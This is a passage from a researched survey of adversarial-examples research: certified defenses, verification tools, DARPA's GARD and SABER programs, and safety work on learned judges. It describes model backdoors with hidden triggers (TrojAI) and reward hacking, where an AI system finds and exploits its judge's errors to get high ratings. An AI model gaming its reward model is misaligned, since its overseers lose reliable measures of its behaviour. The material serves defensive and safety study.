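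Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered images invalid because the original label no longer fitted. Some had become too vague to recognize, while others clearly showed a different object. Researchers usually score attacks on the assumption that a small change leaves the correct label the same, but fooling a robust network sometimes requires changing what the picture shows. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Even then, the network is about 17 percentage points behind, though the human estimate comes from only three people, all from the research team.

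Scale may improve robustness less reliably in language models. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that larger language models have not been consistently more robust than smaller ones.

### Robustness to other perturbations

A network trained against one kind of perturbation can remain weak against others. Training only under the 8/255 bound never includes a large change to a single pixel value, but a Euclidean bound of 0.5, another standard test, lets an attacker change one value by half the brightness range. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that the worst-case gap in accuracy between norms averaged 23.5 percentage points across ten models.

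Adversarially trained networks can also be less accurate than ordinary ones on images with changes that no attacker chose. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs covered in heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%.

Adversarial training improves accuracy on damaged images on average, but fog is an unfavorable case. Across a range of corruptions such as fog and noise, an ordinary network in the ranking is 73.46% accurate. A network trained against maximum-change attacks reaches 82.82%, though some of that gain may come from its larger size and extra training images. A network of the same design, also trained with extra images but against Euclidean attacks, reaches 88.23%.

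## Certified defenses

A certified defense provides a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a stated bound can change the model's prediction. The guarantee, called a certificate, applies to one input at a time. For a picture of a 7, it might prove that the network will classify the image as a 7 no matter how an attacker alters it, as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

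Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate. The model's true robust accuracy is at least this figure and at most its accuracy measured under an attack.

A certificate guarantees that a model's answer will stay the same under any change within a stated bound. This ends the contest between attackers and defenders within that bound, because even an adaptive attack cannot change the answer. A certificate for changes of up to 0.1 does not cover a change of 0.11, a rotated image or a strange photograph chosen to confuse the model. It also doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

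### The linear case

Certificates are easy to compute for linear classifiers. The four-pixel classifier described earlier has weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1 and answers "cat" when its score is above zero. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε does the most damage by moving every pixel by ε in the harmful direction. This lowers the score by

ε × (sum of the absolute values of the weights) = ε × (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 4ε.

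The example image had a score of 0.25. With an ε of 0.05, an attacker can lower the score by at most 0.20, to 0.05, so the answer must remain "cat". With an ε of 0.10, the score can fall to −0.15, as it did in the example attack. The certificate holds for any ε below 0.0625. Because the same calculation gives both the best attack and the proof, the attack succeeds at any ε above that limit.

Neural networks are harder to certify because they are only linear in pieces. Many are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative number with zero. If every unit stayed on the same side of zero, the network would act like a linear classifier. But a perturbation can switch some units on and others off, which changes how much each pixel affects the output.

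### Exact verification

One way to get an exact answer is to check every combination of units being on or off. With 300 units there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Their program, also called Reluplex, tries to examine as few combinations as possible:

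1. Write down what a successful attack would look like, as limits on the inputs and a condition on the output.
2. Represent each ReLU by two variables, its value before and after the unit acts, and temporarily allow them to disagree.
3. Search for values that meet the limits, using an extension of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Repair the units whose two values disagree.
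4. If a unit has needed repair five times, split the problem into one case where the unit is on and one where it is off.
5. Stop on finding values that meet every condition, which are an adversarial example, or on ruling out every case, which proves that none exists.

Reluplex often needed to split on only about 10% of the units, because the bounds it had derived by then settled all the others.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 small networks from a prototype system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLUs. For one flight situation, proving that no input change of up to 0.01 altered the advice took six seconds, but proving it for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours. For another situation, Reluplex found an adversarial example at 0.05 in 24 seconds and took ten minutes to prove that there was none at 0.025.

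Even a small image of a handwritten digit gives a classifier 784 inputs. In 2017, Carlini and three of the Reluplex researchers applied exact verification to a digit classifier, but it had only 72 units and they used only ten test images. Exact methods were also far too slow to use during training, because they would have needed a new search for every image at every step.

### The linear relaxation

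A faster approach replaces the set of outputs an attacker could cause with a larger, simpler set that contains it. If the larger set contains no wrong answers, no attack can succeed. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the network might never produce that output.

Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, built such a set from straight lines:

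1. Working layer by layer, calculate a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u for the value entering each ReLU.
2. If both limits are on the same side of zero, the unit cannot switch, so treat it exactly.
3. Otherwise, allow any output that is at least 0, at least as large as the input, and no more than u × (input − ℓ) ÷ (u − ℓ).
4. For each wrong category, find the smallest possible lead of the correct category over it. If every lead is positive, the image has a certificate.

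Step 3 replaces the bent line of a ReLU with a triangle. If ℓ is −1 and u is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 for an input of 0, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.5. These small overestimates can add up over many units and layers.

Step 4 is a linear program, and solving one for every image and wrong category would take too long. Wong and Kolter used a standard result in optimization, that every linear program has a "dual" problem, any valid solution of which gives a safe limit on the answer. The dual closely resembled the calculation that training software already uses for gradients, so one backward pass through a slightly modified network was enough to compute a limit. They could then train the network to improve the guarantee itself, whereas adversarial training only improves results against the attacks used in training.

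The table gives error rates for their convolutional networks, a design suited to images:

| Data and bound | Ordinary training, unaltered images | Certified training, unaltered images | Certified training, PGD attack | Certified training, proven maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST), 0.1 | 9.36% | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
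| House numbers (SVHN), 0.01 | 16.01% | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

On MNIST, the proven upper limit on the error rate under attack was less than two percentage points above the error rate an actual attack achieved. The defense had greater drawbacks on harder datasets. The error rate on unaltered pictures of clothing more than doubled, and the guarantee for pictures of house numbers covered changes of only about 2.5 brightness levels out of 256 per pixel.

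Training the digit network took five hours and 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. The computation grew with the number of pixels and of units that might switch on or off. Wong and Kolter called the method "completely infeasible" for data like ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

### The semidefinite relaxation

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, developed a different relaxation for networks with one hidden layer. It starts from the gap between the scores of a wrong category and the correct one, which is negative when the network is right. They then set a series of upper bounds, each at least as large as the one before:

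1. The gap after any particular attack.
2. The gap after the best possible attack.
3. The original gap plus ε × (the largest sum of absolute slopes anywhere within the bound).
4. The solution to a quadratic problem.
5. The solution to a semidefinite problem.

If the last number is below zero, so is the first, and no attack can produce that wrong answer.

The third bound extends the linear calculation to a network whose slopes vary. It uses the largest slopes anywhere within the perturbation limit, not just those at the original image, so masking the gradient cannot produce a false certificate. But finding those slopes is intractable in general.

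Raghunathan and colleagues got the fourth bound by letting the slope of each hidden unit take any value from 0 to 1, even in combinations that no image would cause. The resulting problem involves products of pairs of unknowns and is similar to MAXCUT, which is NP-hard. For the fifth bound, they borrowed a method that mathematicians had used on MAXCUT since 1995. It treats each product as a separate entry in a matrix and requires the matrix to satisfy only some of the conditions that real products would. A computer can solve this version efficiently, and needs to do so only once for each pair of categories because it does not depend on the image.

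They trained a network with 500 hidden units to keep this last bound low. It misclassified 4.2% of unaltered MNIST digits, and the certificate guaranteed that no attack with an ε of 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. The strongest attack they tried raised the error to only 15% to 16%. The guarantee was much weaker than Wong and Kolter's 5.82%, which was for a deeper, convolutional network. On networks of the same size and design, the two methods gave comparable guarantees.

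The two groups worked independently. Wong and Kolter's paper appeared shortly after the first version of the Stanford paper, and each group acknowledges the other's work. Wong and Kolter trained a network of the Stanford design so that Raghunathan and colleagues could compare the methods.

### Tighter bounds and the remaining gap

Later in 2018 the Stanford group proposed a new relaxation that worked for any number of layers (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*). It relies on the three conditions that a ReLU with input x and output z satisfies: z is at least 0, z is at least x, and z × (z − x) = 0. The third condition involves products, so the matrix method applies. This method can also track how units constrain each other, whereas the linear relaxation treats each unit separately.

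An example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −0.1 and 0.1, shows the difference. One ReLU receives x₁ + x₂ and the other receives x₁ − x₂. Their outputs add up to at most 0.20. The linear relaxation allows a total of 0.30 because it lets both outputs be too high at once, while the semidefinite relaxation allows only 0.24. If an attacker needed a total of 0.25 to change the answer, only the semidefinite method would certify the input.

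The table compares the methods on three digit classifiers. It gives the error under a PGD attack and the highest error that each certificate allows, for an ε of 0.1 and 1,000 test digits:

| Measure | Trained on the first semidefinite bound | Trained on the linear bound | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| New semidefinite certificate | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear certificate | 97% | 22% | 100% |
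| First semidefinite certificate | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

The new certificate cut the proven maximum error for the original network from 35% to 20% without changing the network. Much of the earlier gap between the proven maximum and the error that attacks caused had therefore come from a loose proof. The new certificate took about 25 minutes per image, compared with 5 minutes for the linear certificate.

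Some of the gap could instead come from weak attacks. When a digit has no certificate and the attack also fails, either the proof is too cautious or the attack missed an adversarial example. Raghunathan and colleagues found that after the attack, the correct category led by an average of 4.5 on digits with a certificate but only 1.2 on those without one, so a stronger attack might well succeed on some of the second group.

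Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, studied a slightly modified version of the attack problem and proved that the semidefinite relaxation is exact for networks with one hidden layer under mild conditions. The relaxation is usually loose for networks with several hidden layers.

Training can also narrow the gap by producing networks that are easy to analyze. The linear relaxation is exact for units that cannot switch between on and off under the allowed perturbations. In the network trained on this relaxation, only 20% of the units could switch on a typical image, compared with 75% in the network trained on the first semidefinite bound. But a network whose units rarely switch behaves more like a linear classifier, which limits what it can learn.

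### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works without analyzing the inside of the network. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and combines the network's answers. After a small perturbation to the image, the distribution of noisy copies still overlaps heavily with the original one, so the combined answer cannot change much.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) applied a technique from research on protecting personal data. Differential privacy adds noise to a calculation on a database so that changing one record barely changes the probability of any result. The paper treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records.

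Their method adds enough noise to withstand attacks of a chosen size. With the privacy settings they used, the top category is certain to stay on top under such an attack if its average score is more than

7.39 × (the next-highest average score) + 0.19.

Scores of 0.90 and 0.05 pass, because the threshold is then 0.56. Scores of 0.70 and 0.20 fail.

Running a network on many noisy copies of an image produced the first certificates for ImageNet. One network had a certified accuracy of 59% against perturbations with a Euclidean size below 0.09. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 68.3%, down from 77.5% without the defense. A certified prediction typically needed 300 noisy copies and took 42 times as long as a single pass through the network.

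Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed that this guarantee was too cautious. They defined the smoothed classifier's answer as the category that the network is most likely to give after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ changes every pixel value. Suppose this category has probability p_A and the next most likely has probability p_B. The answer cannot change under any perturbation with a Euclidean size below

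R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.84. If σ is 0.5 and the network calls 80% of noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog", then

R = 0.25 × (0.84 − (−1.28)) = 0.53.

If the probabilities were 99% and 1%, R would be 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no formula using only these probabilities could guarantee a larger radius.

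No one can compute the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them. They used 100 noisy copies of an image to guess the top category and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for its probability, and assigned all the remaining probability to the runner-up. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, while classifying it without a certificate took 0.15 seconds and 100 copies.

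The table shows their results on 500 ImageNet photographs, with the best noise level for each radius:

| Euclidean radius | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Certified accuracy | Noise level (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the picture. These radii are also small for images of this size. A Euclidean change of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel color photograph, moves each value by only a third of a brightness level. Changing every value by 8 levels, the usual bound for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, would have a Euclidean size of about 12, four times the largest radius in the table.

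The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the network underneath, which may still be easy to fool. An attacker can also exploit the fact that a perturbation just inside the radius can make two categories almost equally likely. Because the program has to estimate their probabilities, it then often gives no answer.

### Verification in 2025 and 2026

Exact verification has become much more practical since Reluplex, partly because newer tools combine it with relaxations. Since 2020 an annual competition has compared these tools on determining whether given networks have given properties, such as robustness around a particular image. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) ranked thirteen tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, first computes linear bounds through the network. If these bounds are inconclusive, it splits the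 problem into cases, as Reluplex did, and computes tighter bounds for each. It runs on graphics processors and handles transformers, the design behind modern language models.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports how this tool performed a year earlier. It settled all 18 questions about VGGNet-16, a large image classifier, and 125 of 200 about vision transformers. On a traffic sign benchmark it settled 43 of 45, but all 43 answers were counterexamples rather than proofs. The share of questions a tool settles is therefore different from certified accuracy, and it can be high even when the networks are not robust.

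Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem. One difficulty is that many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Very close to the boundary between two answers, a running network can therefore give a different answer from the idealized network in the proof.

A more basic limit is that researchers can certify robustness only against attacks they can define mathematically. Wong and Kolter pointed out that attackers had fooled face recognition with specially made glasses, and image classifiers with simple rotations. A bound on how much each pixel changes doesn't cover either attack. Raghunathan and colleagues added that there was no settled mathematical definition of a visible but inconspicuous change, or of rewording a sentence without changing its meaning.

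### Where the ideas came from

The main techniques came from outside adversarial examples research. Katz and colleagues drew on formal verification, in which computer scientists prove that software or hardware meets its specification. They wanted to certify aircraft software. Testing in 1.5 million simulated encounters could not rule out an undetected error, which concerned them with or without an attacker. The relaxations came from optimization, and the first smoothing guarantees from privacy research.

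Security research influenced the motivation for certified defenses more than their mathematics. Wong and Kolter, Raghunathan and colleagues, and Lecuyer and colleagues all cited defensive distillation as a defense that stronger attacks had broken, and presented proofs as a way to escape the cycle of new defenses and stronger attacks. Their funding was more mixed. Wong and Kolter had a grant from DARPA, the US military's research agency, while the second Stanford paper acknowledges two funders concerned with the safety of advanced AI.

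## Military and other government funding

Governments paid for much of the research on adversarial examples and helped fund most of the NeurIPS 2020 papers that Albert and colleagues read. The best-known program is Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which DARPA opened to proposals in 2019. By then the field had been growing quickly for about two years.

### Public money before GARD

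The Army was involved earlier. In 2013 the Army Research Laboratory set up a Cyber Security Collaborative Research Alliance, a group of universities led by Pennsylvania State University under Patrick McDaniel. The alliance studied the defense of computer networks in general. The Army can't have created it to study adversarial examples, because Szegedy and colleagues described them in neural networks that same year. But the alliance already existed when Papernot and McDaniel turned to adversarial images in 2015, and some of their early papers had a co-author at the laboratory. Of all the government programs, this one most plausibly influenced the field before its steepest growth. Its influence came through a few widely used papers, since it never employed many people on the topic.

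The National Science Foundation supports computer security research through its Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace program. In 2018 it awarded about $10 million over five years to the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, which McDaniel also led. That was large for a university grant in this area, but the surge in papers had already started. The research offices of the Air Force and Navy also fund university computer scientists, mostly through separate grants on broad topics, so their part in the growth is hard to isolate.

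### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's GARD program was a reaction to growth that had already happened in adversarial examples research. *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), DARPA's call for proposals of 12 February, describes a "rapidly proliferating field of research" in which dozens of attacks and defenses already existed, attackers were ahead, and the mood was increasingly pessimistic. The same phrase appears on the program's web page, DARPA's *GARD*.

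In its call for GARD proposals, DARPA singled out one existing defense as promising, the kind of adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues had introduced. But it objected that training was slow and that the defense worked only against perturbations that were small by the measure used in training. DARPA wanted GARD to produce defenses that worked against whole classes of attack, and it refused to consider proposals that dealt only with specific attacks.

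DARPA divided the work into theory, defenses and evaluation. The first group would find out what makes a model vulnerable and how much protection is possible with given resources. The second group, which DARPA called the heart of the program, would build defenses. The third would build a test bed and test the defenses against published attacks. An organization working on theory or defenses could not also run the test bed, so no organization would evaluate its own work.

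The program was to last 48 months. In the first 12, each defense would deal with input from a single sensor, such as one camera. The next 18 months would use several sensors of the same kind, and the last 18 would combine different kinds, such as video with sound. All participants had to work on still images, using data sets at least as large as ImageNet, and also on audio or video. Each phase would include at least one test in the physical world, because most research had altered image files, while an attacker can instead alter a physical object, for example by putting a sticker on a street sign.

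Most of the field was studying a much narrower problem. DARPA noted that the literature on audio attacks was much smaller than that on image attacks, and that nobody had yet published a physical audio attack.

GARD barred its research teams from inventing new attacks as part of their work, and the program would rely on published ones. The evaluation team could adapt those attacks to new settings and had to add others as they appeared. The ban fit badly with what security researchers had learned about testing. The ICLR 2018 defenses had failed against attacks designed for them individually, so even a large library of published attacks could make a new defense look stronger than it was.

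### How DARPA planned to measure success

DARPA defined two scores, which compare four accuracy figures:

- N is the accuracy of an undefended model that nobody is attacking.
- P is the accuracy of the undefended model under attack.
- B is the accuracy under attack with an existing defense, such as adversarial training.
- M is the accuracy under attack with the new defense.

The first score is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense recovers:

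recovery = (M − P) ÷ (N − P).

The second compares the new defense with the existing one:

improvement = (M − P) ÷ (B − P).

Suppose a model is 90% accurate normally and 10% accurate under attack. The existing defense raises accuracy under attack to 40%, and a new one raises it to 58%. The new defense recovers 48 of the 80 lost points, for a score of 0.6. The existing defense recovers 30, so the new one's improvement score is 48 ÷ 30, or 1.6. These scores would meet the first year's goals in the table but not those for the second phase.

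| Kind of input | Score | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Recovery | over 0.3 | over 0.7 | over 0.95 |
| Images | Improvement | over 1.3 | over 2 | over 3 |
| Sound and video | Recovery | over 0.3 | over 0.7 | over 0.95 |
| Sound and video | Improvement | over 1.3 | over 10 | over 100 |

The final goals were very ambitious, and some were impossible. In the example, a perfect defense would recover all 80 points and have an improvement score of 80 ÷ 30, or 2.7. A score above 3 is possible only if the existing defense recovers less than a third of the loss, and adversarial training already recovered about half on small color photographs in 2017. The goal of 100 for sound and video could be reached only if existing defenses there recovered almost none of the loss, which DARPA evidently believed.

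The best defended CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a recovery score of about 0.78, which would pass the second-phase goal for images. But the RobustBench attacks are small digital changes to small pictures, and DARPA wanted researchers to move beyond that setting. The model also came from outside GARD's named partners. Bartoldson and several co-authors worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which the US Department of Energy funds.

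### What "safety" meant

DARPA had announced the program six days before the call in a news release, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which calls the problem an "acute safety challenge". The phrase follows an example in which someone alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car reads it as a 45 mph speed limit and drives through. The program's first manager, Hava Siegelmann, added that machine learning had to be "safe and incapable of being deceived".

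Safety here means protecting people from physical harm when an attacker fools a machine. Because that harm comes from an attacker, the motive is security rather than concern about advanced AI.

The topics that DARPA excluded from GARD support this reading. One was general robustness to noise. DARPA reasoned that an attacker can produce, every time, an input so unlikely that random noise would practically never produce it. Someone worried about accidents would want robustness to both attacks and noise, and might care more about noise.

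Bruce Draper took over from Siegelmann shortly before work began. Asked about the wider dangers of AI in the Open Source Initiative podcast interview *How to secure AI systems*, Draper replied that GARD was concerned with adversaries who stop a system from doing what it should. Draper considered how people use a system that works correctly to be a separate question for regulators and policy experts. Draper's nightmare was a city full of self-driving cars that an enemy could crash.

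DARPA did have a larger program, Assured Autonomy, on safety without an attacker. It aimed to guarantee that vehicles and other machines that learn would operate safely in uncertain surroundings, partly through formal verification and partly through monitors that detect when conditions no longer resemble the training data. According to DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology* (2019), a volume of its budget request, the program had $15.7 million in fiscal year 2018 and $17.5 million in 2019, and DARPA requested $25.6 million for 2020. The program's description also concerned ordinary engineering safety and did not mention risks from advanced AI.

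### Money and people

DARPA's *Defense Research Sciences* (2019), another budget volume, lists nothing for GARD in fiscal year 2018 and $6.1 million in fiscal year 2019, which began in October 2018. It requests $17.2 million for 2020. The money came from DARPA's budget for basic research in mathematics and computer science, of which GARD would have received about 8% in 2020. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported that the Pentagon requested $10 million for fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025.

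These three sums total $33 million. If GARD received $10 million to $20 million in each of the three years between 2020 and 2024, the whole program cost roughly $63 million to $93 million. This is only an estimate, and two of the three known figures are requests, which Congress can change. Either total would be a small part of the more than $2 billion that DARPA says it has invested in AI since 2018 under its AI Next campaign.

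In April 2020, Intel (2020) announced that it and the Georgia Institute of Technology would lead one of the research teams. Intel was the prime contractor for the four-year award, which it described only as "multimillion-dollar". The first task was to protect object detectors, which find and label the things in a picture, by checking that their reports were coherent in space, time and meaning. For example, a detector may be under attack if it reports that a parked car vanished for one frame of a video and came back in the next. Intel acknowledged that adversarial attacks were rare.

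Draper counted about 15 partners, and universities did most of the work. Academics developed most of the defense algorithms, while the nonprofit MITRE and companies such as IBM and Two Six Technologies did most of the work on testing. Draper knew of no larger project of this kind.

Even so, GARD could fund only a small part of the field. If half of the 2020 request paid for doctoral students, at $100,000 a year each including tuition and overheads, it would support about 86 students. If each wrote one or two papers a year on adversarial examples, they would produce 86 to 172 papers, or about 4% to 8% of the field's average yearly output since late 2019. These assumptions are generous, because research grants also pay for professors, staff and computers.

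DARPA had told applicants to plan for GARD to start in December 2019, so the program was in its first year when researchers wrote the NeurIPS papers from 2020. More than a third of those papers already had military funding, and much of that money must have come through older or less visible grants.

Draper argued that public money was needed. Silicon Valley had not done more on defenses, Draper thought, because most commercial AI, such as film recommendation, was not critical to anyone's safety. This may explain why companies neglected physical attacks on vehicles, but it fits the history less well, since Google researchers wrote several of the field's founding papers and IBM had started one of GARD's main tools before GARD took it up.

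### Tools and training

In December 2021 DARPA released a collection of free software, data and teaching material from the program. DARPA (2021) explained that methods for testing defenses were few and lacked rigor. Draper wanted to copy cryptographers, who publish their systems and invite others to break them.

Armory, the test bed, tests a defense against known attacks in a chosen scenario and lets others repeat the test. It is meant for people who check systems before their organization uses them, including purchased systems. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library of attacks and defenses, is meant for developers. It also covers tampering with training data, copying a model, and extracting information about the data it was trained on. Many of Armory's attacks come from ART.

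DARPA described ART as an existing platform for sharing work between academics, which GARD was trying to turn into a standard. Researchers had also had the CleverHans library since 2016. GARD maintained and extended existing software of this kind, which is useful work that brings few academic rewards.

The collection also includes APRICOT, a dataset for studying adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that an attacker places in a scene to confuse an object detector. Google contributed the self-study course of deliberately broken defenses, which *AutoAdvExBench* later used to test AI agents. The course may have been GARD's most direct response to the field's main weakness, since it trained people to find the flaws in their own defenses.

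Theory made less progress. In the interview, about a year before the program ended, Draper said that practice was still ahead of theory and that there was "a long way to go". The comparison was again with cryptography, where the length of a key indicates how much work an attacker faces because each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. Nobody has an equivalent measure for the robustness of neural networks in general. Draper did not expect a perfect defense and hoped for a community that would keep supplying new defenses as attacks improved.

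### The handover and the missing scores

GARD wound down in 2024. Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran it, said DARPA had given some of its tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which the Pentagon created in 2022 to spread the use of AI across the armed forces. DefenseScoop quoted him as saying that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against altered sensor data and physical attacks, such as a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus. Some of the algorithms came from work with researchers at Google.

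Turek gave no scores, and DARPA's program page has none, so it is unclear whether any team met the goals in the 2019 call. *GARD* (2022), an entry from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), mostly repeats DARPA's description and contains no results. This is a serious gap for a program with numerical targets and regular evaluations. GARD produced useful software, but that isn't evidence that the defenses worked.

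### Parallel programs and successors

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started TrojAI in 2019 to detect tampered models before anyone uses them. An attacker alters such a model during training so that it behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears, such as a particular sticker. A trigger resembles an adversarial example, but the attacker creates the weakness instead of finding an existing one. TrojAI therefore funded a related subject, although broader counts of adversarial examples research include some papers on it.

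European Union projects began at about the same time or later. ALOHA, which began in 2018, worked on running deep learning efficiently and securely on small devices. ELSA, a network of research groups on "secure and safe AI", began in 2022. DARPA also returned to robustness that year, when it announced a broader program to combine neural networks with logical reasoning. In the announcement, DARPA (2022) listed a lack of robustness, a lack of transparency, and high demands for data and computing among the failings of current machine learning.

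GARD's closest successor is SABER, whose initial notice was DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). The first item the notice cites is the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues that introduced the fast gradient sign method. GARD's rules kept it away from military systems and barred its researchers from inventing attacks. SABER reverses both rules. It funds new attacks on AI, and its red team, a group that plays the enemy, will use them on ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years.

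More than a decade after researchers showed that they could manipulate neural networks, DARPA's *SABER* justifies the program by stating that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Researchers had mostly tested attacks in simulations or under controlled physical conditions, often with full access to the model. An enemy might have to fool a moving vehicle through dust and poor light without knowing what software it runs. GARD had set out to make testing more realistic, but much of that work evidently remained.

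According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, is also interested in how an enemy might combine several kinds of attack. Proposals were due in May 2025 and the work is to take 24 months, so the program should run until at least mid-2027.

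## Safety-motivated researchers and funders

People concerned about advanced AI also studied adversarial examples and paid others to study them, though they spent far less than DARPA. Their main argument is that even without an attacker, a capable AI system trained to get high scores from another model may find that model's mistakes and exploit them, much as an attacker would.

### A system that exploits its judge

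Developers often can't write a formula for what they want a system to do. They can instead train a second model, called a reward model or learned judge, to predict how people would rate the system's behavior. They then train the system to earn high ratings from this judge. The judge is usually a neural network, so it may have the same weaknesses as an image classifier.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, discuss such failures using an imaginary robot that cleans offices. Suppose the robot chooses among cleaning plans, and a judge rates each plan from 0 to 10 based on a predicted picture of the office afterward. For almost every plan, the rating is within half a point of what a person would give. The best plan deserves a 9, so its rating is at most 9.5. But one plan in 10,000 leaves the office filthy in a way that happens to confuse the judge, and it gets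 a 9.9 when it deserves a 1.

Someone who tested the judge on 100 random plans would have a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. But the robot does not choose at random. It picks the plan with the highest rating, so the risk depends on how many plans it considers:

| Plans the robot considers | Chance that it leaves the office filthy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.99% |

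The judge is equally accurate in every row. Only the robot's search improves, and beyond a certain point better search makes the results worse. A system that can use the judge's gradient may find the judge's mistakes much faster than one that tries random plans, because it can do the same calculation that an attacker does on an image.

Amodei and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. If the argument is right, a method that makes classifiers robust might also make judges harder to exploit.

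### Are small changes to images a good model of the problem?

A norm bound limits an attacker to images that barely differ from a known one, but a robot optimizing for high ratings can produce any scene its actions allow. A judge certified to withstand small changes to every training photograph could still overrate a scene unlike any of them. The robot also has to move real objects instead of setting individual pixels, and perhaps no arrangement of furniture would produce the precise pattern of an adversarial perturbation.

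Another difference, according to one critic within the AI safety community, is that an attacker looks for an input the model gets wrong, whereas a system maximizing a score looks for the input with the highest score, which the model may have rated correctly. On this view, the two problems have little in common except that models do badly on some inputs.

The critic proposed a more direct test. A program would receive some examples of an unknown function's values and choose the input it expected to have the highest value. Its score would depend on how far that input's true value fell short of the maximum. Most inputs would have negative values, like most actions open to a powerful AI system, but the program could score zero by declining to choose.

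One reply is that small perturbations are an easier version of the problem, and researchers still haven't solved it. The correct label is known and the attacker has little freedom, but the best model on RobustBench gets more than a quarter of small photographs wrong under attack. This is a reason to doubt that a learned judge would hold up against a capable system with far more freedom. Even if researchers solved the easier version, though, the judge might still fail.

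### Three texts from 2016 to 2021

*Concrete Problems* was a research agenda on accidents, meaning unintended harm that results from poor design. Adversarial examples had a small place in it. One of its five problems was robustness to distributional change, but the main example of that problem was a speech recognizer that learns from clear recordings and then makes confident mistakes on noisy ones, with no attacker involved.

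Amodei and colleagues discussed adversarial examples, which they called "adversarial counterexamples", under reward hacking. One of the six ways they said reward hacking can arise is that a reward may depend on an abstract concept a neural network has to learn, and the network may be vulnerable to such counterexamples. Adversarial training was part of one of their ten suggested remedies, but they warned that it could address only some cases, because a system can also cheat by covering its camera or tampering with the device that records its score. They classed attacks by people as "security", a related topic outside the paper's scope.

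In the February 2017 post, OpenAI gave adversarial examples a much larger role in safety. Its authors included Goodfellow, Papernot and Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher at Berkeley. They began with the hard question of how to ensure that agents much more intelligent than people behave as their designers intend, then pointed out that simple algorithms already behave in unintended ways. They thought adversarial examples were a good place to start because researchers could make progress on them soon, although the problem would take serious effort.

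This argument is looser than the one about learned judges. It treats adversarial examples as an early case of a gap between intention and behavior, but doesn't explain how fixing them would help control a more intelligent agent. The dangers described in the post were also mostly security dangers, such as an altered stop sign, though it mentioned new work on agents that learn by trial and error, in which small changes to the picture made a Pong-playing program move its paddle the wrong way.

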